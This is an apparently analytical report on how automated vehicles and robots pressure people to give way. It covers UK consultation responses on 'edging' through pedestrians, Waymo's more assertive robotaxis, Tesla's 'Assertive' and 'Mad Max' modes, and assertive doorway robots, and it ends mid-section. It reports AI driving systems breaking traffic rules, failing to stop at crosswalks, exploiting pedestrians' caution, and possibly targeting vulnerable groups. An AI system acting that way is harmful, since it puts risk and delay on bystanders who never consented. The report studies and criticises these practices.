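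Norbury, writing for the Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety in *Response to the Law Commissions ‘joint preliminary consultation paper’ on Automated Vehicles*, said that automated vehicles must make vulnerable road users feel safe as well as avoid injuring them, for instance by not passing close to them except in an emergency. That would also rule out the milder remedy that Camara and Fox prefer, making pedestrians uncomfortable by driving close to them.

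### The case for a credible threat

Fox gave the proposal its strongest support. In his response to the Law Commissions, he argued that any vehicle, whoever drives it, must be able to carry out a credible threat if it is to make "any progress at all". The threat could be a collision or another unpleasant consequence, and the vehicle would carry it out extremely rarely. Like Fox's model, the argument is weak because it leaves out politeness and rules.

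Two British developers of driving software made more modest claims. Wayve called edging "likely to be a necessity" in most city centres because of how people already behave, and said it would need rigorous testing and public engagement. FiveAI pointed out that a vehicle may edge through a crowd safely, since passing close to someone does not always mean a high risk of hitting them. But it thought that pedestrians who fail to move should expect some possibility of injury, as they would with a human driver. The law firm Mills & Reeve took a similar view of people who step out when they shouldn't. FiveAI and Mills & Reeve both stressed that the vehicle would be moving slowly.

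FiveAI's comparison is a fair description of streets today, but a human driver who edges forward is looking at the particular people in front of the car and can decide to stop. A company that programs a fleet to edge forward makes that decision in advance, for crowds its engineers will never see.

### The people who do not move

Some supporters tried to separate acceptable from unacceptable edging. The Freight Transport Association would allow a vehicle to edge towards pedestrians who are already moving, because they can get past it, but not towards people standing still. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy, distinguished between edging forward to encourage people to give way and deliberately letting the vehicle touch someone, which it thought "unlikely to ever be acceptable".

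Apollo's rule against contact is better because it protects people whether or not the car has judged them correctly. A moving pedestrian may still be blind or slow, so movement is a poor sign that somebody can respond to a car.

To see why that matters, suppose 2% of the people in a street cannot see, hear or get away from an approaching vehicle, and 95% of the others move when it edges forward. Of every 1,000 people, 20 remain because they can't respond and 49 because they won't. The share of disabled or injured people rises from 2% of the original crowd to 29% of those still in the vehicle's path. If the threat is more frightening and 99% of the others move, only about 10 people remain by choice, and the share who can't respond rises to 67%.

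The better a threat works on people who can respond to it, the more likely it is that anyone still in the way cannot respond. If someone is still in front of a vehicle after it has edged forward, there is therefore more reason for it to stop than there was at the start. Fox's argument points the other way, because a vehicle that always stops at that point cannot credibly threaten a collision. It could still edge forward to signal that it is trying to pass, and many people would probably let it through.

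### Warnings, detours and new offences

Respondents suggested several ways to avoid the problem or make edging safer. Amey, an infrastructure company, proposed an alarm or spoken message like a reversing lorry's. Apollo suggested increasingly strident alerts or spraying water ahead of the vehicle, "for the sake of provoking debate". Warnings give people time to move, but they help deaf people little and can't help someone who is unconscious.

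The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers wanted vehicles to use location and traffic data to route around large crowds. The law firm Weightmans thought vehicles connected to other devices should be able to avoid demonstrations, football crowds or an injured person in the road. Rerouting is the most attractive remedy because it requires nothing from pedestrians, but it can't help a vehicle that is already surrounded.

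Many respondents, including the Automobile Association, the Crown Prosecution Service and Cycling UK, thought the vehicle should hand control back to a person on board. This seems workable in a private car. The Law Commissions' *Automated Vehicles* (2020), a summary of the review's third consultation, cites studies suggesting that people may need 15 to 40 seconds to become fully aware of traffic after taking their attention off the road, and a car stopped in a crowd can wait that long. But a driverless taxi, the vehicle most likely to spend its day on crowded streets, may have nobody on board who can drive.

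Three respondents suggested making it a crime to obstruct an automated vehicle, and two of them noted that its sensors could provide the evidence. This would give pedestrians a reason to move without being threatened with a collision. But obstructing free passage along a highway is already an offence, as the Law Commissions had pointed out. A wider law against jaywalking (crossing away from an official crossing) would restrict everybody who walks to deal with a few people who block cars on purpose. Local authority officers who manage rights of way added that most rural roads have no pavement, so people have to walk in the carriageway.

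Britain has never had a jaywalking law. In 2018, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales thought it unjustified "at this time" to restrict pedestrians to make up for the shortcomings of automated vehicles. They did not rule out reconsidering if the technology's overall benefits were large enough.

### Predicting who will give way

A vehicle that can predict which pedestrians will step back can edge towards them and wait for the others. Fox warned the Law Commissions about this when answering a separate question about whether somebody should audit the data used to train driving software.

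To predict how assertive a pedestrian will be, researchers use body language and might also use gender and age. Fox mentioned early signs that older pedestrians may be bolder than younger ones, because they count more on drivers letting them cross. Assertiveness might even correlate with skin colour. Such traits could improve predictions and so prevent collisions, but Fox saw "big ethical questions" about how far to use them.

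Prediction can also turn a partial difference between groups into a complete difference in treatment. Suppose people in one group give way to an edging car 80% of the time and people in another 40% of the time. If the car edges forward whenever it predicts, from a person's group, that they will probably yield, it will edge towards everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. It will do this even when a person in the first group is bold and a person in the second is timid.

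FiveAI argued that differences between groups are acceptable if every group gets a common minimum level of safety. That standard would not prevent the outcome in the example, because the car could be equally safe for both groups while one of them did all the waiting. The Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research, which tests vehicles, took a stricter view and called any discrimination based on legally protected characteristics unlawful and unacceptable. The University of York pointed to a German ethics commission that would prohibit driving systems from basing decisions on age, gender or physical or mental constitution.

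Of the 115 respondents who addressed the question about audits, 69 favoured them and six opposed them, though many had doubts about how they would work. Mills & Reeve thought it better to test how the finished system treats a representative sample of people. That seems right for this problem, because the training data could accurately record who gives way, and the unfairness would come from how the car uses it.

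Fox also reported that, in informal conversations, a car maker whose brand is associated with "assertiveness and masculinity" had shown some interest in programming its cars to match. Transport Systems Catapult, a technology centre, likewise feared that manufacturers left to set their own ethics policies would compete by, for example, making cars that cut in more aggressively to save time. Of 115 respondents, 71 said developers should have to publish such policies and 11 said they should not have to.

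### From a question to a "careful and competent" driver

In 2019, the Commissions left open their question about edging. They concluded that developers and regulators needed to work together to adapt road rules, and encouraged the government to consider setting up a forum for this. The Law Commissions' *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022) shows that they were still consulting on the forum in their third round.

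Their final report came out in January 2022. It recommended that the government publish a safety standard against which to measure automated vehicles. The Commissions had consulted on three possibilities:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

Respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general but were divided beyond that, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers. The government set out its choice in the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), which is also the source of this account.

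The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that roads in Great Britain are safer with the vehicles than without them. Ministers must have particular regard to the statement when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely.

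The Department for Transport published a draft with ten principles on 17 June 2026. It sets the standard at equal to a careful and competent driver rather than higher, and describes that driver through behaviour instead of crash figures. None of the ten principles mentions edging, pushing in or assertiveness, but several of them bear on the question:

- Vehicles should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide for road users.
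- They should behave predictably, in a way that other road users understand, and signal their intentions clearly.
- They should seek to minimise risk to everyone and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.
- They should interact safely with all road users and be considerate around those most at risk, including children, older adults and disabled people.

On any natural reading, the principle on minimising risk rules out programming a vehicle to hit a person it could have stopped for. The principle on predictability is also a problem for Fox's model, because a vehicle that shows clearly what it will do removes the uncertainty that the threat depends on.

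Slow edging that always stops before contact is harder to judge. Under Rule 194 of the Highway Code, drivers at pedestrian crossings should not harass people by revving the engine or "edging forward". Elsewhere, the test is what a careful and competent driver would do, and the Commissions began by observing that human drivers with the right of way sometimes edge forward. Whoever assesses the vehicle must therefore answer the 2018 question. An assessor could reasonably approve a car that creeps out of a car park through a stream of shoppers and reject one that does the same to a group standing still.

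The draft also does little to stop a car from choosing whom to pressure. Its principle on groups concerns risk, so a car that made one group wait without endangering it would probably comply with it. The duty to be considerate might cover some of these cases, but it is vague.

One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around automated vehicles that are too cautious. The department reported this as a possible drawback of setting a standard above "careful and competent". The same worry about pedestrians led the Commissions to ask about edging.

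If a car hurt someone while edging through pedestrians, a person in the driving seat would probably not be to blame. The Law Commissions proposed that when an automated system drives in a way that would be criminal for a human, the regulator should take it up with the company behind the system. Prosecutors could consider corporate manslaughter, but the Law Commissions noted that this offence covers only deaths and is hard to apply to large companies, whose senior managers may be remote from the relevant decisions.

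### What is on British roads in late 2026

The statement is not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. Two days later, Salisbury's *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (2026) still described the principles as a draft. A minister told Parliament in December 2025 that the Act would take full effect in the second half of 2027, according to Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025). In June 2026, the lawyers Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted that the government had not yet listed any vehicle as automated under the earlier 2018 Act.

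Wayve told the Commissions that edging would probably be necessary. It now carries passengers in London through Uber, with a licensed driver on board. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Answer 65 driverless car questions before industry takes shape* reported in November that Waymo and Baidu were preparing services there too.

The early complaints in London are about hesitation as well as danger. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports evidence of "vehicle hesitancy and unexpected manoeuvres causing risk". In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, the transport journalist Wolmar (2026) described overtaking a test car that had stopped in the middle of a one-way street, apparently because it could not determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. If so, the test car stopped because it failed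 to interpret the scene, and threatening pedestrians would not have got it moving.

### "Given, not taken"

In 2017 Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving. The rules are a mathematical model that companies can adopt, not a law. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues designed them so that a car that follows them never causes an accident. One principle is that right of way is "given, not taken", which sounds like a ban on edging into gaps.

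The phrase has a narrower meaning in the model, where a car with priority must not insist on it when someone else has gone first, and must brake if that would prevent a crash. A separate rule, against reckless cutting in, requires a car that moves into a gap to leave the driver behind enough room to stop if the front car then brakes hard. That room is the distance the rear car travels while its driver reacts and brakes, minus the distance the front car travels while braking.

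In the earlier merge, a car doing 25 metres per second pulls out 20 metres ahead of a driver doing 30. Suppose the driver takes 1 second to react, might be speeding up by 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 4. The driver needs 159 metres to stop. If the car in front can brake at 8, it stops in 39. The safe gap is therefore 120 metres, and under the model, the merge would clearly be forbidden.

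In a slow queue the model is much more permissive. If both vehicles are moving at 2 metres per second, the same calculation gives a safe gap of just under 5 metres. A car could pull in that far ahead of a patient driver and still comply, though the driver would lose a place in the queue. The model limits how much danger a car may create but not how often it may make others give way, so it would allow a vehicle to creep towards pedestrians and stop, but not to carry out Fox's threat of a collision.

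### Manipulation and vulnerability in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, bans two practices that have some bearing on exploiting caution. The first is using subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The second is exploiting a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

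A car that edges into a gap would rarely meet these tests. It usually deceives no one, because the driver behind can see what it is doing and has a good reason to brake. Ordinary caution is not one of the listed vulnerabilities, and losing a few seconds is not significant harm. A car that picked out elderly or disabled pedestrians because they were likely to give way would come much closer to breaching the second ban, especially if it put them at risk of injury.

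Even then, the ban might not apply. Under Article 2 of the Act as adopted in 2024, only a few of its provisions cover high-risk AI systems in products that fall under EU vehicle-approval law, and Article 5 is not one of them. Driving software would normally count as such a system because it is a safety component of a vehicle that needs approval. The exemption does not depend on how the car behaves, so it would also cover the exaggerated, misleading swerve that Losey and Sadigh describe.

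## Robotaxis and driver-assistance modes made more assertive

Under Britain's draft safety principles, assessors would decide how far a vehicle may press people to move. In the United States, where robotaxis already carry passengers in more than a dozen cities, the companies have mostly decided this for themselves.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. For years they were known in San Francisco for their politeness. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the other car go first.

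Waymo's cars had become more assertive by late 2025, Bindley reported in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". The change seems to have come gradually through software updates. In June 2025, the local news site SFist (2025) summarised a San Francisco Chronicle report on Waymos that began to roll at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. William Riggs, an engineering professor who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" in them.

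### Why Waymo wanted firmer cars

Ludwick said Waymo made its cars more assertive because overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and because the company could not otherwise have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, after one sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now finds that they get around as well as an Uber driver.

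A passive car that gives up its turn mostly moves delay from one queue to another, but hesitation delays both queues. Suppose each car takes 3 seconds to clear a four-way stop, and a robotaxi lets another driver go out of turn. The robotaxi and everyone behind it lose 3 seconds, while the other driver and everyone behind them gain about as much. But if the other driver takes 2 seconds to realise that the robotaxi is waiting, both queues lose those 2 seconds. Ludwick's first reason is therefore a good argument for a car that promptly takes its own turn, but it does not justify taking other drivers' turns.

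A few weeks after Bindley's article, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco and showed the danger of cars that won't proceed. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. More assertiveness would not have solved this, because the cars had trouble handling intersections without working lights, and a bolder car with the same trouble might have hit somebody.

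David Margines, another product director at Waymo, also defended the change in the Chronicle report, but on different grounds. He said that an assertive car is more predictable because it does what people expect of other drivers, and that Waymo's data showed the new behaviour had made its cars safer. SFist noted that it had not seen the data. The argument about predictability is sound at a four-way stop, where a car that arrives first and doesn't go confuses other drivers, but it is weaker at a crosswalk, because few pedestrians expect a car to start moving while they are still next to it.

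### Gaps, broken rules and pressure

News reports on the new style tend to mix three kinds of driving. A car may take a lawful gap, moving or turning into a space that nobody else has to give up. It may break a traffic rule, whether or not anyone nearby has to react. Or it may press people to yield, so that they have to brake, wait or hurry to avoid a collision, which it can do without breaking any rule.

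Here is how the reported incidents sort out:

| Reported behaviour | Broke a traffic rule? | Pressed someone to yield? |
|---|---|---|
| Going first at a four-way stop after arriving first | No | No |
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a stopped truck | Yes, on a strict reading | Only if oncoming cars had to slow |
| Making a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign | Yes | None reported |
| Changing lanes without signalling | Probably | None reported |
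| Leaving a four-way stop alongside the next car to avoid waiting for a turn | Probably | Probably |
| Accelerating once a pedestrian had passed the car's front | Technically | Slightly |
| Not stopping for a pedestrian at a marked crosswalk | Probably | Yes |

The U-turn took place in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, in September 2025, in front of two police officers who were looking for drunk drivers. They pulled the car over, and a Waymo employee apologised through its speaker. Nobody seems to have given way to the car as it turned. Ludwick uses the double yellow line as an example of conflicting rules, since drivers must not cross it but must not obstruct traffic either. Waymo told Bindley that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but would not discuss particular violations.

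The pedestrian in the table, Marc Schreiber, was in a crosswalk in front of a Waymo. The car started to accelerate as soon as he had cleared the front of it. "I was taken off guard," he told Bindley. The car left him a smaller safety margin than pedestrians normally have, though it did not take his turn or delay him, because he had already gone first. The smaller margin would matter more to someone who walks slowly or might turn back. If people come to expect cars to do this, some will hurry across, and the cars will gain time from their caution.

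The last row has the clearest case of pressure, and it happened before the reported change. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) recounts how the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past while he was trying to use a marked crosswalk. Fowler would step onto the white stripes, look at the car and wait to see what it would do, and he was the one who yielded. One columnist's experience at one crossing can't show how common this was, but it suggests that Waymos may have been less deferential to pedestrians even when they gave way to every driver at a junction.

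Some incidents in the coverage fit none of the three kinds. In *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, Wilkins links the new driving style to a cat and a dog that Waymos hit and to a car that drove into a police standoff. He offers no evidence that the reprogramming caused any of these incidents.

### The safety record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides the best independent evidence on Waymo's crashes. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is difficult because companies had to report every crash, however minor, to the federal government, while people often report nothing. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, and had 736 crashes left after removing duplicates and ineligible cases, such as those on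 private land. They read the description of each crash and judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of them to the police.

Of these, 64 involved Waymos with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. The table gives crashes per million miles, leaving out freeways:

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phoenix** | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| **San Francisco** | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
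| **Los Angeles** | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| **Austin** | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| **All four** | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo's mix of cities does not explain the result. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove lowers the human average only to about 3.8. Austin is the exception, but Waymo had just two crashes there in slightly more than half a million miles, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate in Austin would have been about half the human rate.

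Some of the more detailed comparisons also rest on very few crashes. Three of Waymo's crashes involved cyclists, a slightly higher rate than for human drivers, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% lower than theirs to almost four times as high. The human average includes people who were drunk, tired or on the phone, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out. Beating that average is therefore easier than matching the careful and competent driver of the British standard.

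These figures don't cover the assertive style, because the data end in December 2024. But they can help test one argument for it, that timid cars cause accidents by stopping when the driver behind expects them to go. If that were a serious problem, other drivers should have rear-ended Waymos unusually often when the cars drove more politely. They did so 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that politeness made rear-end collisions more common.

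Waymo's own figures cover a later period. At the time of Bindley's article, the company reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It has since put the reduction at 95%, with 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. If the new style had caused many more injuries, the reduction in serious-injury crashes should have shrunk. But the figures are cumulative, so a recent worsening would take time to show. *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, calls it "baffling" that Waymo seems to treat its record as a cushion for experimentation. That criticism is fair only if the experiments reduce the safety margin, and no published figures show whether they do.

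### The freeway ban of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave two main examples: three Waymos had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions at the construction site. It then stopped freeway driving in all its markets, which *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists as the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter), this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California.

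On 20 November, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update concerning both closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. An earlier recall in 2026, of almost 3,900 cars, also concerned freeway construction zones.

Neither the regulator's stated reasons nor the reports of the recall blame the new, more assertive driving style for cars trying to drive past police roadblocks. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, attributes the problem to situations the software did not expect, such as officers weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back. If the software did not recognise a roadblock, driving past it was not an attempt to make the police give way. The remedy would be better recognition, since a more timid car might still have driven into the closure.

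### What crash counts leave out

When a robotaxi pressures someone into giving way, no crash occurs and nothing is recorded. Crashes happen only when the person doesn't give way, so a fleet could exploit the caution of the people around it far more while its crash rate hardly changed.

As an invented example, suppose a fleet has one contested encounter per mile, and pushing ahead leads to a crash once in 10 million attempts. If the cars push ahead in 10% of encounters, then in a million miles people give way 100,000 times, and the pushing adds 0.01 crashes. If the company raises the share to 50%, people give way 500,000 times and the pushing adds 0.05 crashes. At 2 seconds each, the extra concessions take up about 220 hours of other people's time. The crash rate rises from, say, 1.28 per million miles to 1.32. To tell that difference from chance, researchers would need about 6.5 billion miles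 of driving in each style, or 130 times the distance Waymo drove in the insurance institute's study.

Other measurements would show the change much sooner:

- Hard braking by others. Count how often another driver brakes harder than some limit, such as 3 metres per second squared, just after a robotaxi enters their path.
- Pedestrian waiting time. Measure how long people stand at a crossing as a robotaxi approaches, and what share of the cars stop for them. Fowler's dozen recordings were a crude version of this.
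- Near misses. Traffic engineers use the time to collision, which is the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. They also use the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it, which would suit Schreiber's case.

No single one of these measurements is enough. In the earlier example of a car that pulls out to pass a truck, an attentive driver brakes at only 2 metres per second squared and loses 1.7 seconds. A count of hard braking would miss that, so somebody would have to measure the delay too. And if pedestrians learn that robotaxis don't stop, they may wait well back from the kerb, and both near misses and hard braking will fall even as the cars become more assertive. Each measurement also needs a comparison with human drivers at the same place and time, because any car that joins busy traffic sometimes makes somebody slow down.

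Waymo should be able to calculate most of this already, since its cars track the people and vehicles around them to drive. Regulators do not ask for it. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not even the miles they drive, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. Until companies publish figures on concessions, outsiders can't tell whether "confidently assertive" cars mostly take their own turn or other people's.

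### Tesla lets the driver choose

Waymo chooses one driving style for its fleet and gives passengers no say, while Tesla lets the person in the car choose. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, usually called FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a human driver has to watch the road and remains responsible.

In 2021, Tesla offered FSD drivers three profiles: "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive". According to the on-screen description, a car in "Assertive" would follow other cars more closely, change lanes more often to gain speed, and stay in the passing lane. It might also make rolling stops, passing stop signs slowly without halting.

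In early 2022, after discussions with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the rolling stops with a software update. According to Tesla's recall report, a car would make a rolling stop only at an all-way stop between roads with low speed limits, if it was moving at no more than 5.6 miles per hour and the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

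The recall therefore removed the part of the profile that was designed not to impose on anyone. It left in place the shorter following distance, which puts pressure on the driver in front. The regulator still had a good reason for the recall, because a full stop also protects a cyclist the software has failed to detect. But regulators have a clear rule to enforce at stop signs and no comparable rule about how often a car may make other people move over.

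Tesla went further in October 2025 with a profile called "Mad Max". According to the release notes, it drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA told reporters that it was in contact with Tesla about the new mode and that the human behind the wheel was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

### The federal inquiries

On 7 October, shortly before "Mad Max" came out, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. It listed 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most reports concerned cars that drove through red lights or into oncoming lanes. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have come to a complete stop and then set off while the light was still red. That looks more like a misread signal than assertive driving.

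The document opening the inquiry does not mention driving profiles. By 3 December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints. In a letter to Tesla that day, it asked for 33 details about each incident, including the software version, the mileage and any warnings to the driver, but not the profile the driver had selected. The vehicle logs that NHTSA also requested may record the profile. Without knowing it, nobody can say whether cars in the more assertive profiles break the law more often.

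Progress has been slow. In January 2026, Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand. In March, NHTSA gave it until 13 April to answer part of the request. Also in March, Electrek counted three open federal inquiries into FSD. The other two were about poor visibility and how Tesla reports crashes. After nine crashes, one of them fatal, NHTSA had just upgraded the visibility inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

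On 9 October, NHTSA (2026) began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported three more fatal crashes in cars using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. They also reported on how much of the federal records the public cannot read. The software being on during a crash does not necessarily mean that it caused the crash, let alone that an assertive setting did.

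### Who gains and who pays

A driver who picks a faster profile gets all of the time it saves. On a 20-mile freeway trip, driving at 75 miles per hour instead of 70 saves about 70 seconds and makes the braking distance about 15% longer. The driver shares the risk of a crash with another car and may be taken to court over it. But the people who brake, move over or wait at the kerb get nothing in return and had no say in the choice of profile. Each owner also has a reason to choose a more assertive profile than the others, since assertiveness benefits an owner most while it is rare.

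Assertive driving also benefits Waymo's passengers and burdens other people, but Waymo sets the driving style for all its cars and is accountable for their combined effect. It can lose its permit for a whole state's freeways, as it did in November. A Tesla driver who selects "Mad Max" adds very little to the overall burden and will probably never hear from anyone who had to brake.

### Giving instructions to a machine

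How people set such controls depends on what they are thinking about at the time. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, had people play a game in which self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the driving version, each player decided whether to run the air conditioning, which made their own car more comfortable but harmed the environment for everyone. Players who programmed an automated vehicle to make this decision cooperated more than those who made it themselves as they went along. The researchers argue that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent, so people think about wider goals.

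This is encouraging for anyone who worries that owners will order their cars to bully people. But nobody in the game had to brake or risk a crash, so it was not a game of chicken. De Melo and colleagues also found that people's past experience affected how they programmed the machine, so a driver who has been cut off all week may choose differently from a volunteer in an experiment. A Tesla driver can also change the profile mid-journey, while late and stuck behind a slow car, when the immediate reward is hard to ignore and a name like "Hurry" makes it more prominent.

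The way a machine takes instructions also affects how honestly people use it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about three quarters were when they had to write explicit rules for a machine that would report for them. Fewer than one in five chose full honesty when they only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them get false reports without explicitly asking for them.

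The two sets of experiments had conflicting results on whether delegation makes people behave better, and lying about dice is different from cutting in front of somebody. Even so, a driving profile is much more like the dial than the written rules, because someone who selects "Assertive" never has to say that a stranger should brake for them. If the menu instead had owners choose whether the car should pull out when the driver behind will have to slow down, some would still say yes, but they would know what they had asked for.

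## Service and delivery robots that get people to step aside

Unlike a car in "Mad Max" mode, a cleaning robot usually can't injure someone who doesn't get out of its way, because it is slow and stops before it touches anyone. If neither the robot nor the person gives way, both lose time. Such robots make it possible to examine the pressure on people to give way with most of the danger removed.

In a game of chicken between a person and a service robot, the worst outcome is a standoff instead of a crash. Suppose letting the robot through a door delays a person by 4 seconds. Anyone who is sure the robot will wait longer than that saves time by giving way at once. The robot would also save time by giving way to a person who was sure to outwait it, but its owner probably values the robot's time less than a person in a hurry values their own. A service robot can therefore get people to give way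 by waiting, whereas a car would need the threat of a collision.

### Who goes first through a door

Thomas (2019), in *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments*, a doctoral thesis, describes a robot that negotiates doorways with people. It adapts an earlier method, modelled on animals' aggressive displays, for two robots that meet in a corridor. The new version works by waiting:

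- When a person blocks the doorway, the robot backs up half a step and stops.
- It then waits before trying to go through. The more assertive its setting, the shorter the wait.
- If the person comes forward during the wait, the robot backs away and turns aside.
- If the person is too close once the robot is moving forward, it stops. It carries on if they back off. If they stay, it waits again, this time longer the more assertive its setting, and then retreats.

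Assertiveness here means being quick to start and slow to give up. Someone who knows the rule can always make the robot give way by standing still, but only after a delay. Thomas did not want the robot to always defer to people, because letting them go first may not be quickest for everyone.

*Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* (Babel, Kraus and Baumann, 2021) reports that people respected the robot's right of way in only half of the encounters. Participants focused on getting through as quickly as they could, and some wanted the robot to say something. Thomas found a link between accepting the robot socially, respecting its right of way and getting through the door efficiently.

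In *Right of Way, Assertiveness and Social Recognition in Human-Robot Doorway Interaction*, Thomas and Vaughan (2019) then made the robot more communicative and assertive so that people would recognise its right of way. It decided who should go first and acted confidently on that decision. Participants were divided over the robot, a reaction that Thomas calls "Agency Alienation". An average score is misleading when opinions are split like this, because a robot that some people accept and others resent can score the same as one that everyone finds tolerable.

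In open space people may give way without any such prompting. Souères, Crétual and colleagues (2017) studied people walking across the path of a mobile robot and found that they preferred to let it pass, even when they had been likely to pass first. They used a different strategy with other people. Walkers are probably cautious because they are unsure what the robot will do, so a robot can benefit from caution that nobody designed it to exploit. The contrast with the doorway may arise because slowing for a step is less inconvenient than standing back from a door.

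### Asking, ordering and threatening

Franziska Babel, a psychologist who has studied these conflicts since her time at Ulm University, has tested what a robot should say to get people to step aside. In the 2021 study, she and her colleagues compared 15 strategies in two online experiments. In the first, 61 people, mostly students, watched short videos of three robots and a human cleaner. They then imagined loading luggage into a station locker while a cleaner needed them to move. Each person read about five of the strategies and chose whether to move at once, move, finish first or stay put.

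The robot might wait or ask, "Would you please clear the way for me?" It might explain that it had to clean there, order "Step aside!", or threaten to call security. It might also drive closer, or keep going until it touched the luggage.

The harsher strategies were less popular than the friendly ones, as Babel and colleagues had expected, but they also produced significantly less compliance, not more. When the robot promised to thank people aloud, so that others would notice, 86% said they would move. When it grew louder to draw attention to the person in its way, 41% said so, and 11% refused outright. Only about 20 people judged each strategy, so the individual percentages are rough. Almost every strategy, though not the command, worked better than waiting in silence.

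The second experiment moved the conflict to the participant's own kitchen, 15 minutes before a party, with 93 people of more varied ages. Compliance was lower. A robot that asked for a small favour before asking people to leave got 46% to go, about the average for the friendly strategies. One that said "Thank you for leaving the kitchen" before anyone had agreed to go got 26%. About a third of the participants refused when the robot gave an order or threatened to go on strike, and nine said they would switch off a robot that used one of the harsher strategies.

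In the kitchen, people were more likely to comply if they found the robot's behaviour acceptable. In the station, acceptance and compliance were unrelated, and people complied more when they thought the robot had the power in the situation. That measure of power is partly circular, because one of its questions asked who had asserted themselves, and someone who steps aside will naturally name the robot. Still, Babel and colleagues plausibly suggest that people in public may obey a robot they object to because they feel weaker and know that others are watching.

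Gentleness seems to work best for a robot that meets the same person every day. In *It Will Not Take Long!* (Babel, Hock and colleagues, 2022), 103 people dealt with a household robot six times over two online sessions. The most effective approach was to play down the request and thank people who complied, and trust in the robot rose over time. It was the only approach for which people said they would comply about as often as for a member of their household. But people who hear "It will not take long!" every day will learn whether it is true.

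### A robot that jumps the queue

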